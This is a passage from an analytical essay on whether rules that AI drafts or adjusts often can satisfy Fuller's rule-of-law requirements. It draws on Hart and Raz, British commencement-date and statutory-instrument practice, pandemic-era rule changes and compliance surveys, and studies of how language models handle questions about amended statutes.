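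Critics of rule-bound government have long disliked this slowness. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the complaint to Plato, who thought human affairs too unstable for fixed rules and preferred the judgment of an expert. Later writers argued that someone must decide in a crisis and that long deliberation gets in the way. Delay can do damage because a harmful rule stays in force while a committee discusses its replacement.

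Slowness doesn't guarantee deliberation, either. Time is useful only if people spend it reading, objecting and answering objections. In the 76 days before Kingsland passed its data-centre ordinance, nobody corrected its reference to a zone that the city didn't have. The city also skipped the public hearing, where a resident might have noticed the error.

Fast drafting could leave more time for this. A council that saves six weeks of writing could spend them on hearings, and residents could use AI to understand the draft. But people still need time to learn that a proposal exists, talk to each other and change their minds. A government that revises a rule every night can't give them that time, although it could let them deliberate about the goal or formula behind the revisions.

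### Rare lawsuits, opaque officials and cheap reasons

One reply is that most people never litigate, but they need to know what the law requires almost every day. Fuller would have had some sympathy with this. According to Luban, Fuller considered litigation a poor and even perverse focus for understanding what lawyers do. Luban compares this focus to studying marriage by looking at divorce.

The reply gives a good reason to care about guidance, but a hearing can also benefit people who never attend one. If one motorist proves that the camera misreads plates, the city may have to refund hundreds of others. Officials also have a reason to decide carefully if they might have to defend their decisions. This wider benefit shrinks with micro-directives, because a ruling on one person's command may reveal little about anyone else's. The fact that few people need a hearing also doesn't settle what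 a government owes those who do, including people facing the penalties and serious losses for which Waldron drew up his list.

Defenders of automation can also say that human officials are often opaque. Pasquale himself cites a study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team unexpectedly lost, though presumably no judge gave the loss as a reason. Testers could run the same case through a machine a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, to see which facts affected the sentence, which nobody can do with a judge. Pasquale also concedes that people often deal with rude and overworked officials, and that many who deserve a lawyer can't afford one.

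This is a serious objection to any comparison between a real machine and an ideal judge, but it supports testing machines more than it supports abolishing hearings. A juvenile who gets an unusually long sentence can at least ask a higher court to review it. If testers find a similar bias in a machine, somebody still has to admit the fault and reopen the old cases, and the machine's transparency doesn't determine who has that responsibility.

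The most promising reply is that AI could supply reasons at low cost. A language model could explain every decision to the person affected, in their own language, and answer follow-up questions at any hour. Many people would get more explanation than any official has ever given them.

The explanation may not match the decision, though. Suppose a system refuses a café its licence, and a language model writes a letter giving the lack of a second sink as the reason. The owner installs one, applies again and is refused again, because the system had relied mainly on the café's location. Even if the letter was accurate, the rule might have changed before the owner reapplied.

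A legislature could deal with both problems by making the stated reason binding, so that an owner who installs the sink within three months gets the licence. The authority would then have to leave the rule unchanged for those three months. An official would also need the power to change the decision if the owner showed that the café already had two sinks. Otherwise the owner could get a polite reply from the model to every argument and still be refused the licence.

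## The case for letting details move inside a stable framework

The café owner needed the licensing authority to keep one rule unchanged for three months. The authority could have kept revising the rest of its code, and the owner would still have known what to do about the sink. Perhaps a lot of law could work this way, with details that change often and a few almost fixed rules that govern how they change. On this middle view, rules that a machine adjusts can satisfy the rule of law, provided the rules for changing them are stable, public and binding on the rule-maker.

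### Rules about changing rules

H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's leading opponent, gave the standard account of how law provides for its own revision. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a community with no legislature, courts or officials, only primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. These rules change very slowly, as a habit becomes a duty or as people stop minding when someone breaks an old rule. If a disease spread through shared wells, the community would have no recognised way to adopt a rule against sharing them.

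Hart's remedy is "rules of change", which give a person or body the power to introduce new primary rules and remove old ones. They can also specify who may legislate, by what procedure and within what limits. He adds a rule of recognition, which lets people tell which rules are valid, and rules of adjudication, which empower someone to decide whether a person has broken a rule. For Hart, each addition is a step from the pre-legal world into the legal one. On this account, the power to revise rules deliberately is part of what makes a legal system, so revision can't be a defect in itself.

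But a stable rule of change isn't enough. Hart also imagines a kingdom where whatever the king, Rex, enacts is law. That rule is public and might never change, yet it protects nobody, because it doesn't limit what Rex may enact or when. A statute that let a machine "revise any rule at any time" would give people no more protection.

Raz's requirement that stable general rules guide the making of fast-changing orders fills part of this gap. For the licensing office that changed its own deadline from 30 days to 60 on day 29, a higher rule could provide that a new deadline covers only applications filed after the change. The office could still revise the deadline every week, but it would have to meet the deadline in force when each application was filed.

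The middle view shares a weakness of Raz's position. *Strong version of the rule of law* reads him as requiring only the rules about rule-making to be general, and criticises him for denying that the rule of law forbids systematic discrimination. On that reading, a stable framework could let a machine set harsher limits for one ethnic group and adjust them daily. To prevent this, the framework or some other law has to require equal treatment.

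Governments have long worked with frameworks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern statutes often leave executive agencies to write the detailed rules. This is fairly uncontroversial when an agency only fills in details, but it threatens the rule of law when a government uses its rule-making power to expand its own authority. So whoever changes the details shouldn't be able to change the framework by the same quick route. For example, a minister might set a fee each month, while only parliament could raise the maximum.

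*The Regulatory Frontier*, a white paper the World Economic Forum developed with the Cabinet secretariat of the United Arab Emirates and Boston Consulting Group, describes regulation as turning from static rules into "a form of modern infrastructure". The comparison suits the middle view quite well, since a railway can change its timetable every season only because the track stays in place. Lawmakers have several ways to keep the legal framework stable while the details change, and most of them are older than AI.

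### Fixed starting dates

Britain has tried limiting the days on which new rules can start. From 2004, domestic changes to employment law took effect only on 6 April, when the tax year begins, and 1 October, when the government revised the minimum wage (Eurofound, *Government introduces standard commencement dates for employment law changes*, 2004). The government later applied the same two dates to most domestic regulation affecting business. An employer could then check for changes twice a year instead of every week.

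The UK government's *Common Commencement Dates* (2010), a guide for officials, shows how strict the scheme was meant to be. Each January the government would publish a list of the regulations it expected to start on the next two dates. Departments had to hold back even rules that helped business, to keep the dates consistent. A helpful rule ready on 2 October would therefore wait 186 days.

It's less clear how much the scheme achieved. The hope, according to the guide, was that firms would notice changes more and comply better, but the guide gives no measurements. At the time, about half of the regulation affecting British business came from the European Union, and nearly all of that fell outside the scheme. The dates also don't limit the number of rules, so 300 could start on the same day.

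Witnesses told a House of Lords committee that the government was amending systems before British schools had fully implemented them, according to the UK Parliament's *Cumulative impact of statutory instruments on schools*. In response, the government agreed to group the changes on common dates, but a school that needed two years to adopt a new system could still have faced four rounds of amendments in that time.

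Fixed dates also reduce the number of AI-drafted amendments people have to learn. If a system redrafts the same clause nine times between April and October, only the ninth version needs to take effect, so the drafting can go as fast as anyone likes. Lawmakers can do the same for many dynamic rules by fixing the day of recalculation, as with yearly tax bands. The best interval depends largely on how burdensome each change is for the people who have to adapt. But fixed dates don't work for a speed limit that has to change with the fog.

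### Minimum notice

A minimum notice period gives people time before an announced rule takes effect. In Britain, ministers make many detailed rules through statutory instruments, which are laws that Parliament has authorised them to write. These normally take effect at least 21 days after ministers present them to Parliament. Under the 2010 guide, 21 days is a bare minimum, and departments should publish guidance for businesses 12 weeks ahead.

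The restaurant that needs six weeks to install a ventilation system can't comply within 21 days, but it could within 12 weeks. A single notice period for all rules will be too short for some and needlessly long for others, so it would make more sense to base the period on how long compliance takes. The guide describes something close to this, a "compliance date" later than the date on which the rule takes legal effect. A rule on radio transmitters, for instance, could let owners replace old equipment in stages.

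Even when people have notice of a rule, it can take effect before the checks that could stop it are finished. In a timeline published by the UK Parliament, a minister signed one instrument on 1 September 2025, and it came into force on 1 October. The committee that examines instruments for legal and drafting faults didn't report until 22 October, and the period for objections ended on 2 November. The committee found nothing to draw to Parliament's attention, but if it had, people would already have been living under a faulty rule for three weeks.

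When a machine issues commands on the spot, people may get only seconds of notice. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 31 metres a second, so a driver who can read a sign from 300 metres away has just under ten seconds to slow down. That may be plenty of time to obey a lower speed limit, but it is too little to obey a command to fit winter tyres.

### Upper and lower bounds

Bounds let a number change within a range that people know in advance. If a machine may set a road's speed limit anywhere between 50 and 80 kilometres an hour, someone considering a house 40 kilometres from work along that road knows that the commute will take between 30 and 48 minutes at the limit.

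A bound on the size of each step can help with longer plans. Suppose the factory's emissions limit starts at 100 units, and a machine may tighten it by at most 2 per cent a year. After *n* cuts of the maximum size, the limit is

100 × 0.98ⁿ.

If the factory needs its expensive filter only when the limit falls below 80, the owners can work out the earliest date they could need it. Eleven cuts bring the limit to about 80.1 and twelve bring it to about 78.5, so they won't need the filter before the twelfth cut. They can plan their borrowing around that worst case even though they still don't know what the machine will do.

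This protection depends on the words "a year". If the statute allowed a cut of 2 per cent at each revision and the machine revised the limit weekly, the factory could need the filter in twelve weeks. A lawmaker who caps the size of each cut therefore also has to cap how often the machine can make one.

A formula with no upper bound can produce a result that lawmakers won't accept, as happened with the British state pension. Under a policy known as the triple lock, the government raises the pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. This guarantees a minimum rise but sets no maximum. In 2021, earnings were rebounding from the pandemic, and the formula would have raised pensions by about 8 per cent. Parliament suspended the link to earnings for a year, and pensions rose by 3.1 per cent instead. The suspension was lawful, and many people thought it sensible,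 but it showed pensioners that the formula held only while its results were affordable. An upper bound set beforehand might have made the suspension unnecessary.

Bounds can also be too wide to help people plan. If a rule only requires a licence fee to be between 10 and 10,000, a market trader could hardly base a business on it.

### An archive of every version

If a rule changes often, a person accused of breaking it in March must be able to find the March version in June. The UK's official legislation website already shows many statutes as they stood on earlier dates, though its editors once fell badly behind with amendments. An archive like this doesn't slow down rule changes, but it lets people prove what the rule was when they acted and stops an authority from quietly replacing one version with another.

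An archive of enacted laws can still mislead readers, because an enacted provision may not be in force. The Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, cites a 2022 estimate by the House of Lords Library that 480 Acts passed between 1960 and 2020 contained at least one provision that ministers had never brought fully into force. For example, governments delayed, redesigned and finally abandoned a cap on what people pay for social care, but the provisions are still in the Care Act 2014.

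A member of the House of Lords said in a 2013 debate that people assume an Act takes effect once Parliament passes it (Parallel Parliament, 2013). The speaker had counted 45 sections and seven schedules in a single Act that ministers hadn't implemented in whole or in part. An AI system that produced amendments faster than ministers could bring them into force would add to this backlog, so the archive should show clearly when each provision applied.

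For a dynamic rule, the archive has to contain the formula, the data that went into it and each result. Otherwise a trader can see that yesterday's fee was 43 but can't check whether it should have been 34. Micro-directives are harder to archive, because the authority would have to keep each command with the sensor readings and the version of the model that produced it. The storage would be cheap, but a complete archive of driving commands would be a record of where everybody drove. A public archive would have to leave out names and journeys, so only the driver and a court could see the full entry.

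### Protection for people who relied on the old rule

Lawmakers can let an old rule continue for people who have already acted on it, a practice called grandfathering. The plumber who borrowed money for a diesel van in March could keep driving it into the city for three years, and so have time to pay off the loan. The ban would still apply to anyone who bought a diesel after it took effect.

European administrative law has a broader principle of legitimate expectations. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as requiring public authorities to observe their earlier practices and promises, or properly justify a change. The protection this gives depends on how strongly courts enforce it, while grandfathering has the advantage that nobody has to sue.

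Grandfathering also has drawbacks. The United States' Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new industrial plants but was much more lenient toward existing ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running. Grandfathering can also prompt a rush to buy before the cutoff. If the city announces in March that vans bought before May will be exempt, dealers may sell a year's worth of diesel vans in April.

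Frequent revision adds another problem. If a city changes its vehicle standard every month and protects each buyer for three years, 36 versions will apply at once. Software at the city boundary could easily look up when each van was bought, but the plumber's competitors might find it harder to accept that their identical vans were kept out because of their purchase dates.

### Expiry dates

A rule with an expiry date lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Governments often prefer the weaker requirement to review a rule by a certain date. British departments generally have a statutory duty to review regulations with significant effects within five years. Fewer than 40 per cent of regulations are reviewed by the deadline, according to *Defra improves performance on post-implementation reviews but other departments lag behind* (2025) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the evidence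 departments give for their regulations.

Public embarrassment seems to help a little. In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee published a league table of late departments, and by December the number of overdue reviews had fallen from more than 80 to 47. The committee's *Post-implementation reviews* (2025) shows that the transport department cut its backlog from 36 to 9, but the housing department still had all six of its overdue reviews and gave no date for finishing them. Regulations stayed in force while their reviews were overdue, so a department lost little by being late.

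Even a completed review may have no effect. The Social Market Foundation's *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (2023) compared reviews in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, and found that governments failed to use the results when they later changed the rules. It attributes the shortage of reviews partly to their small political benefit and to worries about exposing past failures. AI could make reviews much cheaper, which is one attraction of the Emirates' plan to monitor every law, but it would not make ministers more willing to publish evidence that a policy they favoured had failed.

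A real expiry date is harder to ignore, but it creates uncertainty. A firm that must comply with a rule until 2030 doesn't know what will replace it, or whether anything will. If a thousand rules expire in the same year, a busy parliament may also renew them all in one vote without reading them. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to experiments and emergency measures than to rules that people rely on when they build houses or factories.

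### Official machine-readable law

In a "rules as code" project, officials write a rule in a form that software can run, usually alongside the ordinary text. A payroll program could then apply a new tax rate as soon as it takes effect. Drafters could also test a proposed amendment on thousands of imaginary households and find out, for example, that it would take a benefit away from widows with two jobs.

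The results so far are encouraging but modest. In 2018 a New Zealand government team of policy officials, legal drafters and programmers modelled existing rules as code, and found that this is hard when nobody had code in mind when writing the law. French researchers created Catala, a programming language for statutes, and used it to write out France's family-benefit rules. In doing so, they discovered a bug in the government's own software, which is evidence that writing law as code can expose mistakes, but also that official code can apply a rule wrongly without anybody noticing.

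Lorry driving is a good test because European lorries already carry a digital tachograph, which records driving and rest. Guintchev and colleagues examine Article 6.1 of the EU regulation on drivers' hours. It limits daily driving to nine hours, which a driver may extend to ten no more than twice a week. The rule looks ideal for a computer to apply.

Suppose a driver has already used both extensions this week and then drives for ten hours overnight from Sunday to Monday. The regulation's week ends at midnight on Sunday, so the shift spans two weeks. The driver has broken the limit if the shift counts towards the first week, but not if it counts towards the second. Article 6.1 doesn't specify which, so a programmer has to choose. Guintchev and colleagues report that difficulties in computing the regulation's driving and rest times have led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany, and that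 even terms the regulation defines, such as "driving time", cause trouble.

Writing the law in a formal language, with exact symbols and definitions, would force lawmakers to settle the Sunday question themselves. But most drivers couldn't read the result, and it might not give reasons for a decision or make the underlying data easy to recover. Guintchev and colleagues describe these advantages and drawbacks but don't choose between the two languages.

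Lawmakers who publish a law as both text and code have to decide which version prevails if the two conflict. If the code prevails, a programming error becomes law in a language few citizens understand, but if the text prevails, people may be punished for trusting the official code. The best solution is probably to let the text prevail and protect anyone who followed the official code in good faith. Even then, someone has to check that the two versions of each amendment match, which is a lot of work if amendments come every week.

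### What each device repairs

The table compares the three kinds of rule on Fuller's eight requirements. Italics mark a device that repairs or reduces a failure to meet one.

| Requirement | AI-drafted amendment | Dynamic rule | Micro-directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Usually met | Met if one formula covers everyone | Fails if a command fits only one person; *bounds* that apply to everyone help |
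| Publicity | People miss one change among many; *fixed dates*, *archive* | Fails if the formula or data are secret; *archive* | Only the recipient sees the command; *archive* without names |
| Prospectivity | Fails if backdated; *minimum notice* | Fails if a result applies before people can see it; *minimum notice* | Fails if the command comes too late to obey; *minimum notice*, perhaps in seconds |
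| Clarity | Depends on the drafting; no device | The formula may be too complex; *machine-readable law* gives the result, *bounds* give the range | The command is clear but its basis may not be; no device |
| Consistency | New clauses clash with old ones; *machine-readable law* helps find clashes | Two formulas give conflicting results; *machine-readable law* | Two systems issue conflicting commands; *machine-readable law* helps only if both use it |
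| Practicability | Rules change faster than people can adapt; *minimum notice*, *protection for reliance* | A result demands too much; *bounds* | A command demands too much; *bounds* |
| Stability | Too many amendments; *fixed dates*, *protection for reliance* | Results swing widely; *bounds*, *fixed dates* | No command lasts; *bounds* |
| Congruence | Officials apply an old version; *archive* | Software departs from the published formula; *archive*, *machine-readable law* | There is no published rule to compare with the command; *bounds* supply a partial one |

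Expiry dates don't appear because they don't repair any of these failures directly. They're more useful for limiting exceptions to the framework.

The last column relies heavily on bounds, and this is the main difficulty with micro-directives. A rule that every speed limit must be between 50 and 80 kilometres an hour is general, public and stable, but it leaves open what a particular driver must do. The narrower the range, the more the bounds function as an ordinary rule and the less the machine adds. If the range were 64 to 66, the legislature could set a fixed limit with nearly the same effect.

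Hart held in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of the same book, that a large society must rely mainly on general rules rather than individual directions. If people couldn't apply general standards without further direction, he thought, nothing we now recognise as law could exist. Machines have weakened the practical side of this claim, since they can direct millions of people individually. But Hart wrote only that law deals "predominantly" with classes of people and acts. That leaves room for micro-directives in limited areas of a legal system, such as motorway signs, but much less for a system made mostly of them.

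### Formulas that nobody can follow

Critics can object that a stable, public formula does little good if nobody understands it. A city might publish every line of a model with hundreds of inputs and leave residents no better informed than if it had kept the model secret.

The rule of law has never required everyone to understand every rule without help. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that much modern law is technical, and that some writers ask only that professionals can get a reliable picture of it. A formula that a competent accountant can follow would meet that test, but a large machine-learning model may not, because even the engineers who built it often can't predict what it will do with new data without running it.

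People need to be able to predict roughly what a formula will require of them. Suppose a city charges households for water by the unit. The price is 1.00 while the reservoir is at least 80 per cent full, and rises by 0.02 for each percentage point below that, up to a maximum of 2.00. When the reservoir is 60 per cent full, the price is 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.40. A household that hears about a drought can guess that its bill will go up, and roughly by how much.

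Now suppose the city replaces this formula with a model that also uses weather forecasts, energy prices and forty other inputs, but keeps the limits of 1.00 and 2.00. Hardly anyone can predict next month's price, but a household that uses 100 units still knows its bill will be between 100 and 200. An official calculator couldn't predict the rain, but it could show the household today's price and how that price would change if the reservoir fell by ten points.

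The bounds therefore protect the household even if the formula doesn't. This is a decent reply for a water bill, where the worst case is 200, but a poor one when the decision is whether someone keeps a home or a licence, because the range then includes losing it. For decisions like that, lawmakers would do better to require a formula simple enough for the person affected, or at least their adviser, to work through by hand. The city would lose some accuracy, but Fuller thought lawmakers should be willing to accept that.

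### Exceptions that swallow the framework

Every framework needs a way to deal with emergencies. If a batch of baby milk is poisonous, nobody wants the ban to wait until 6 April. But if a government can call anything an emergency, the framework no longer limits it.

The British dates had exceptions for threats to public safety and urgent action against tax avoidance, among other things. Ministers could also depart from the dates if they gave their reasons when seeking approval from colleagues. The guide said exceptions would be "extremely limited", but it was only guidance, and the people it was meant to restrain decided when it applied.

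Britain also has an urgent procedure for statutory instruments. As the UK Parliament's *Made affirmative* explains, in the most common form of the procedure an instrument takes effect before Parliament has approved it, but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set period. An expiry date is most useful here, because the government can act at once but needs Parliament's agreement to keep the instrument in force.

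Governments can still use the urgent procedure as a shortcut. In 2019, as Britain prepared to leave the European Union, the government withdrew a draft instrument that had been before Parliament for ten weeks without a debate or vote in either House. It replaced the draft with an instrument of the same name under the urgent procedure, which became law immediately and would lapse unless both Houses approved it by 17 October. The Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* also reports that a parliamentary committee found another urgent instrument, on product safety, to be defectively drafted. The government admitted the defect. A slower procedure might have missed it too, but the faulty text would not already have been law when the committee examined it.

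The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses setting emergency rules in advance, which many countries relied on during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such rules make a government's emergency powers more predictable, but they can create a "rule-of-law-lite" that gradually replaces the normal rule of law.

AI could make this more likely. A tax authority's software might detect a new avoidance scheme every day and draft a clause to close it the same day. Each clause could legitimately qualify as urgent. After a year, the authority would have changed the tax code 365 times under an exception, and the two fixed dates would apply only to the remaining changes.

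A legislature could make this harder by making every emergency rule expire after a short period, say 28 days, and forbidding the authority to reissue it without a vote. It could also keep the bounds in force during an emergency, so that the authority could act quickly but only within them. Somebody outside the authority would have to decide whether each case was urgent, and publish how often they found that it was. If most changes in a year went through the emergency route, the legislature would need to redesign the ordinary one.

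## Can people know and follow rules that keep changing?

Britain used its urgent procedure heavily during the coronavirus pandemic. From March 2020, ministers made regulations on who could leave home, meet friends or open a shop, and they kept amending them for about two years. Human drafters wrote the regulations, but people would face something similar if a government put AI-drafted amendments into force as soon as they were ready. The pandemic is probably the best evidence we have on how a whole population copes with fast-changing rules, though the virus was also disrupting people's lives.

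### A new version every week

Lock (2023), in *Delegated legislation in the pandemic*, counts more than 580 pandemic-related statutory instruments that the government laid before Parliament between March 2020 and May 2022, or about five a week. Nobody had to know all of them, but some of the rules that ordinary people had to follow changed very often. The regulations on travel into England began in June 2020, and by the end of December the government had reached amendment number 29. A family planning a trip abroad faced a new version roughly once a week.

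That amendment appears in the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Response to Call for Evidence on UK Public Health Emergency Powers*, which also shows how little notice people got. Ministers used the urgent procedure twice in 2017, four times in 2018, and 100 times under a single public health act in the two years from February 2020. In the 2021–22 session, when most restrictions had gone, 86 instruments had "coronavirus" in their titles. Of these, 13 took effect before ministers had laid them before Parliament, and 22 took full effect within 48 hours of being laid.

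The committee accepted that rising infections abroad could justify such haste. It was less convinced of the need to rush travel exemptions for poultry slaughterers and railway engineers, or rules on outdoor weddings that took effect within a day although officials had been working on the policy since 2019.

Shoppers in England also had little warning of the rule on wearing masks in shops. It came into force in July 2020 within 12 hours of the government's guidance on it, according to a BBC report listed by the Inner Temple Library (2020).

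Even people who looked for the current rule could struggle to find it. Some instruments let a minister switch a requirement on or off by announcing the decision on the government's coronavirus web page, which the committee says "rapidly became very large indeed". Each instrument came with a memorandum meant to explain it to lay readers. In its memoranda, the health department often recited the history of obsolete versions and then wrote, for example, that the new instrument would apply "easements made elsewhere in England" to certain areas, without saying what the easements were.

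### What people said they understood

University College London's COVID-19 Social Study asked people how well they understood the pandemic rules. In the strict lockdown of spring 2020, 90 per cent of people across the UK reported a broad understanding. By summer, as governments lifted restrictions, the figure had fallen to 75 per cent in Scotland, 61 per cent in Wales and 45 per cent in England, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Less than half of people in England understand current lockdown rules*. Fewer than one in ten adults in England said they understood the rules completely.

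Understanding in England had improved only a little by the autumn. The Nuffield Foundation's *Half of public don’t ‘fully understand’ current COVID-19 lockdown rules* reports that 51 per cent of people there understood the majority of the rules and 13 per cent understood them fully. Across the UK, the share who fully understood the rules then rose to a peak of 35 per cent in February 2021, during another national lockdown, and fell to 29 per cent by May as restrictions eased again.

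So people felt surest of the rules when the rules were strictest. This fits the view that change causes confusion, but easing a lockdown also makes the rules more complicated, and the survey can't separate the two effects. "Stay at home" is simple. A rule that lets two households meet in a garden but not in a kitchen, unless one of them is a person living alone, would confuse people even if it were never amended.

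The gap between England and Scotland is more informative. Both countries faced the same virus in the same summer, so fear and illness alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 30 percentage points. But Scotland also had its own rules, timetable and daily briefings, so the pace of rule changes is only one possible reason.

These are also self-reports, and people can feel certain and be wrong. The Nuffield Foundation's *Less than a third of people completely understand COVID-19 rules* reports that in May 2021, 79 per cent of people said they understood most of the rules, while 91 per cent said they complied with most of them. So at least 12 per cent said they followed most of the rules without saying they understood most of them.

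Someone who stays at home and wears a mask everywhere will obey nearly any version of the pandemic rules without reading them. But they may also give up things the law allows, such as visiting a widowed father, because they aren't sure what is still lawful. People can therefore comply at high rates even when the rules fail to guide them. Caution also doesn't help people comply with a rule that requires a particular act, such as filing the right form by the right day.

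### When the police charge people wrongly

Officials also had trouble keeping up, and the evidence for this isn't self-reported. The Crown Prosecution Service, which runs most prosecutions in England and Wales, reviewed completed cases under the two main kinds of coronavirus law. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave police powers over people who might be infectious. The Health Protection Regulations contained the lockdown rules and changed much more often.

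| Review | Regulations: wrongly charged | Act: wrongly charged |
|---|---|---|
| First review | 12 of 187 (6%) | 44 of 44 |
| October 2020 | 10 of 91 (11%) | 31 of 31 |
| January 2021 | 39 of 154 (25%) | 14 of 14 |

Scottish Legal News' *England* gives the figures for the first review, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *October's coronavirus review findings* and *January's coronavirus review findings* give those for the other two. Dearden, in the Independent, reports a larger total of 359 wrong charges out of 1,252, including all 232 charges under the Act. Excluding those, 127 of 1,020 charges were wrong, or about 12 per cent.

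The Act has a far worse record, although it changed less. It covered only potentially infectious people, but in the first review, prosecutors found no evidence that any of the 44 cases involved such a person. Officers had used an unfamiliar law and misread who it covered. Any new law can be misread this way, even if it is never amended, so the Act cases are weak evidence about constant amendment and better evidence about what happens when officials get no time to learn a rule before they enforce it.

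The errors under the Regulations fit the worry about changing rules better. In the first review, most of them came from applying Welsh regulations in England or the reverse. An officer near the border had two sets of rules to follow, and either might have changed since the last shift. The error rate also rose from one review to the next, as one would expect if amendments were accumulating. But the October figures mostly cover older cases, since police had brought 86 per cent of those charges in April and May. The mix of cases may also have changed, so the rise is only weak evidence that amendments caused more errors.

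Some people wrongly charged under the Act may still have been guilty of breaking the Regulations. Most of the charges in the October review also came alongside charges for other offences. But the reviews covered only prosecutions, so they left out any errors in the fixed penalties that police issued without going to court.

These were failures of what Fuller called congruence, since officials weren't applying the rules as published. The reviews caught many of them, but only because prosecutors rechecked every case by hand. In January, 11 cases under the Regulations had to return to court. A government that changed its criminal rules every week would need reviews like these permanently.

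### Guidance that looked like law

Much of the confusion arose instead because the government published advice and legal duties side by side, often in the same tone. In spring 2020, for example, official guidance told people in England to exercise once a day, but the English regulations, unlike the Welsh ones, set no daily limit.

The legal scholar Tom Hickman argues in *The continuing misuse of guidance in response to the pandemic* that blurring law and guidance confused the public and the police, and was an abuse of authority. Dearden reports that MPs also said some officers appeared to be enforcing guidance rather than the law. A House of Lords committee later found that the government had "misrepresented" the law several times, according to Local Government Lawyer's *UK Government "misrepresented" the law and eluded parliamentary oversight*.

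Misleading guidance makes it hard to blame the confusion about Covid-19 rules on rapid amendment. If ministers had frozen the regulations in April 2020 but kept publishing misleading guidance, many people would still have got the law wrong. The UK Government (2026) now lists a failure to provide "clear, unequivocal public health messaging" among those that the official Covid-19 inquiry exposed.

The law was also too slow in one respect. The Lords scrutiny committee criticised long delays between the announcement of restrictions and the publication of the legal text, which left people unsure whether masks were advised or legally required. A fast drafting tool could have helped by producing the regulation on the day of the announcement. Ministers would still have been responsible for leaving enough time between publishing the text and enforcing it.

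The government also kept rushing regulations after the emergency. Some benefit claimants had been allowed to limit their job search to their previous occupation and pay for 13 weeks, and in February 2022 the government cut this to four. It laid the regulations before Parliament on 7 February and brought them into force the next day. When the Lords committee asked what harm the usual 21 days' notice would have caused, the minister couldn't explain.

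### Whether people would call it law

People may obey a rule and still doubt, as Fuller did in the worst cases, that it deserves to be called law. In *Fuller and the Folk*, Donelson and Hannikainen (2020) asked laypeople and experienced lawyers about Fuller's principles to test whether they share that intuition. Both groups thought that hypothetical laws would have to respect the principles, such as the one against retrospective laws. Overall, though, the paper's abstract describes the support for Fuller as "limited and fickle".

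In a larger study of this question, *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues divided 3,054 people from eleven countries into two groups. They asked one group whether there *could* be laws that violate certain procedural principles, such as laws that apply retrospectively or that nobody can understand. They asked the other group whether there *are* any such laws. As the researchers had predicted, the first group answered that such laws cannot exist, while the second answered that they do.

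Different people answered the two questions, so no participant had to contradict themselves, but the combination of answers still needs explaining. People may use "law" partly as the name of an ideal, much as someone might insist that no real doctor could poison a patient while knowing that a few have. If so, people hold law to a high standard even though they think governments often fall below it.

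These results give Fuller limited support on fast-changing rules. They suggest that people in very different legal systems recognise something like his requirements, but they don't show that people would refuse to treat a bad rule as law once a legislature had passed it. The second answer suggests that many would still treat it as law.

Stability is also harder to test by asking people than prospectivity, because each person must decide what counts as changing "too often". A useful study would describe the same building code to several groups, telling one that it is revised daily, another monthly and another yearly, and ask each group whether a builder ought to be bound by it.

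### Trust and unequal burdens

Constant change probably reduces trust in the law, but the British evidence isn't enough to establish this. Confidence in the government changed during the pandemic for many reasons, including deaths in care homes and the discovery that people in Downing Street had broken the lockdown rules. Someone who lost faith in 2021 may have been reacting to events like these rather than to changes in the rules.

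Rapid rule changes could raise or lower trust in a government. People may trust it more if it lifts a restriction as soon as infections fall, but they have less reason to trust it if it uses the same emergency procedure to help a favoured industry. The Lords committee thought that commercial concerns seemed to lie behind the quarantine exemptions for slaughterers and engineers. A quarantined traveller could reasonably resent those exemptions, even if they understood the rule.

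There is better evidence that keeping up with rule changes is harder for some people than for others. The Nuffield Foundation reports that in May 2021, understanding of England's Covid rules was markedly lower among adults aged 18 to 29 than among older adults. Younger adults may have paid less attention, or they may have had more to keep track of, since rules about pubs, shared flats and universities all affected them.

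Rapid change can be hardest on people who already have little room for error. Suppose a bookkeeper loses her job and expects to have 13 weeks to look for similar work before she must consider other jobs. If the limit suddenly drops to four weeks and she misses the news, she may turn down a warehouse job and lose part of her benefit. A claimant with a welfare adviser would probably hear about the change in time. In the United States, low-income people get little or no help with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to a Legal Services Corporation figure that Durham Law School researchers cite in a recent study of AI advice.

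### Advice from the wrong year

The people who most need help with a changing rule often can't afford a lawyer, which is a good reason to take AI advisers seriously. Supporters of micro-directives expect machines to read the law for people. Chatbots already answer legal questions in seconds, so researchers can now test how well they answer when the law has recently changed.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, built such a test from amended German statutes. They had a language model write 697 questions, and legal experts kept the 312 that depended on which version of the law applied. In one, a landlord ends a tenancy in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing with a signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough.

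For questions like this one, the researchers chose models whose training ended before the amendments. Without any help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 24 per cent of the time. Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would have done better. Claude at least declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions, while ChatGPT-5.1 answered every one and usually applied the old rule with confidence.

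Web search raised the scores to 47 and 63 per cent. Filtering the statute by date worked much better. The researchers' program picked out the date of the events from the question, discarded every version not in force on that date, and gave the model the relevant paragraphs from what remained. Both models then got between 83 and 87 per cent of the outcomes right.

Once a new law is in the training data, models can make the opposite mistake and apply it to disputes that older law still governs. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but older law still governs many disputes about earlier events, such as a guarantee given in 2016. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cases drawn from 51,956 Chinese judgments and scored them on whether they chose the right provisions in the right version. All nine scored above 70 per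 cent when the new code governed and below 25 per cent when the old law did.

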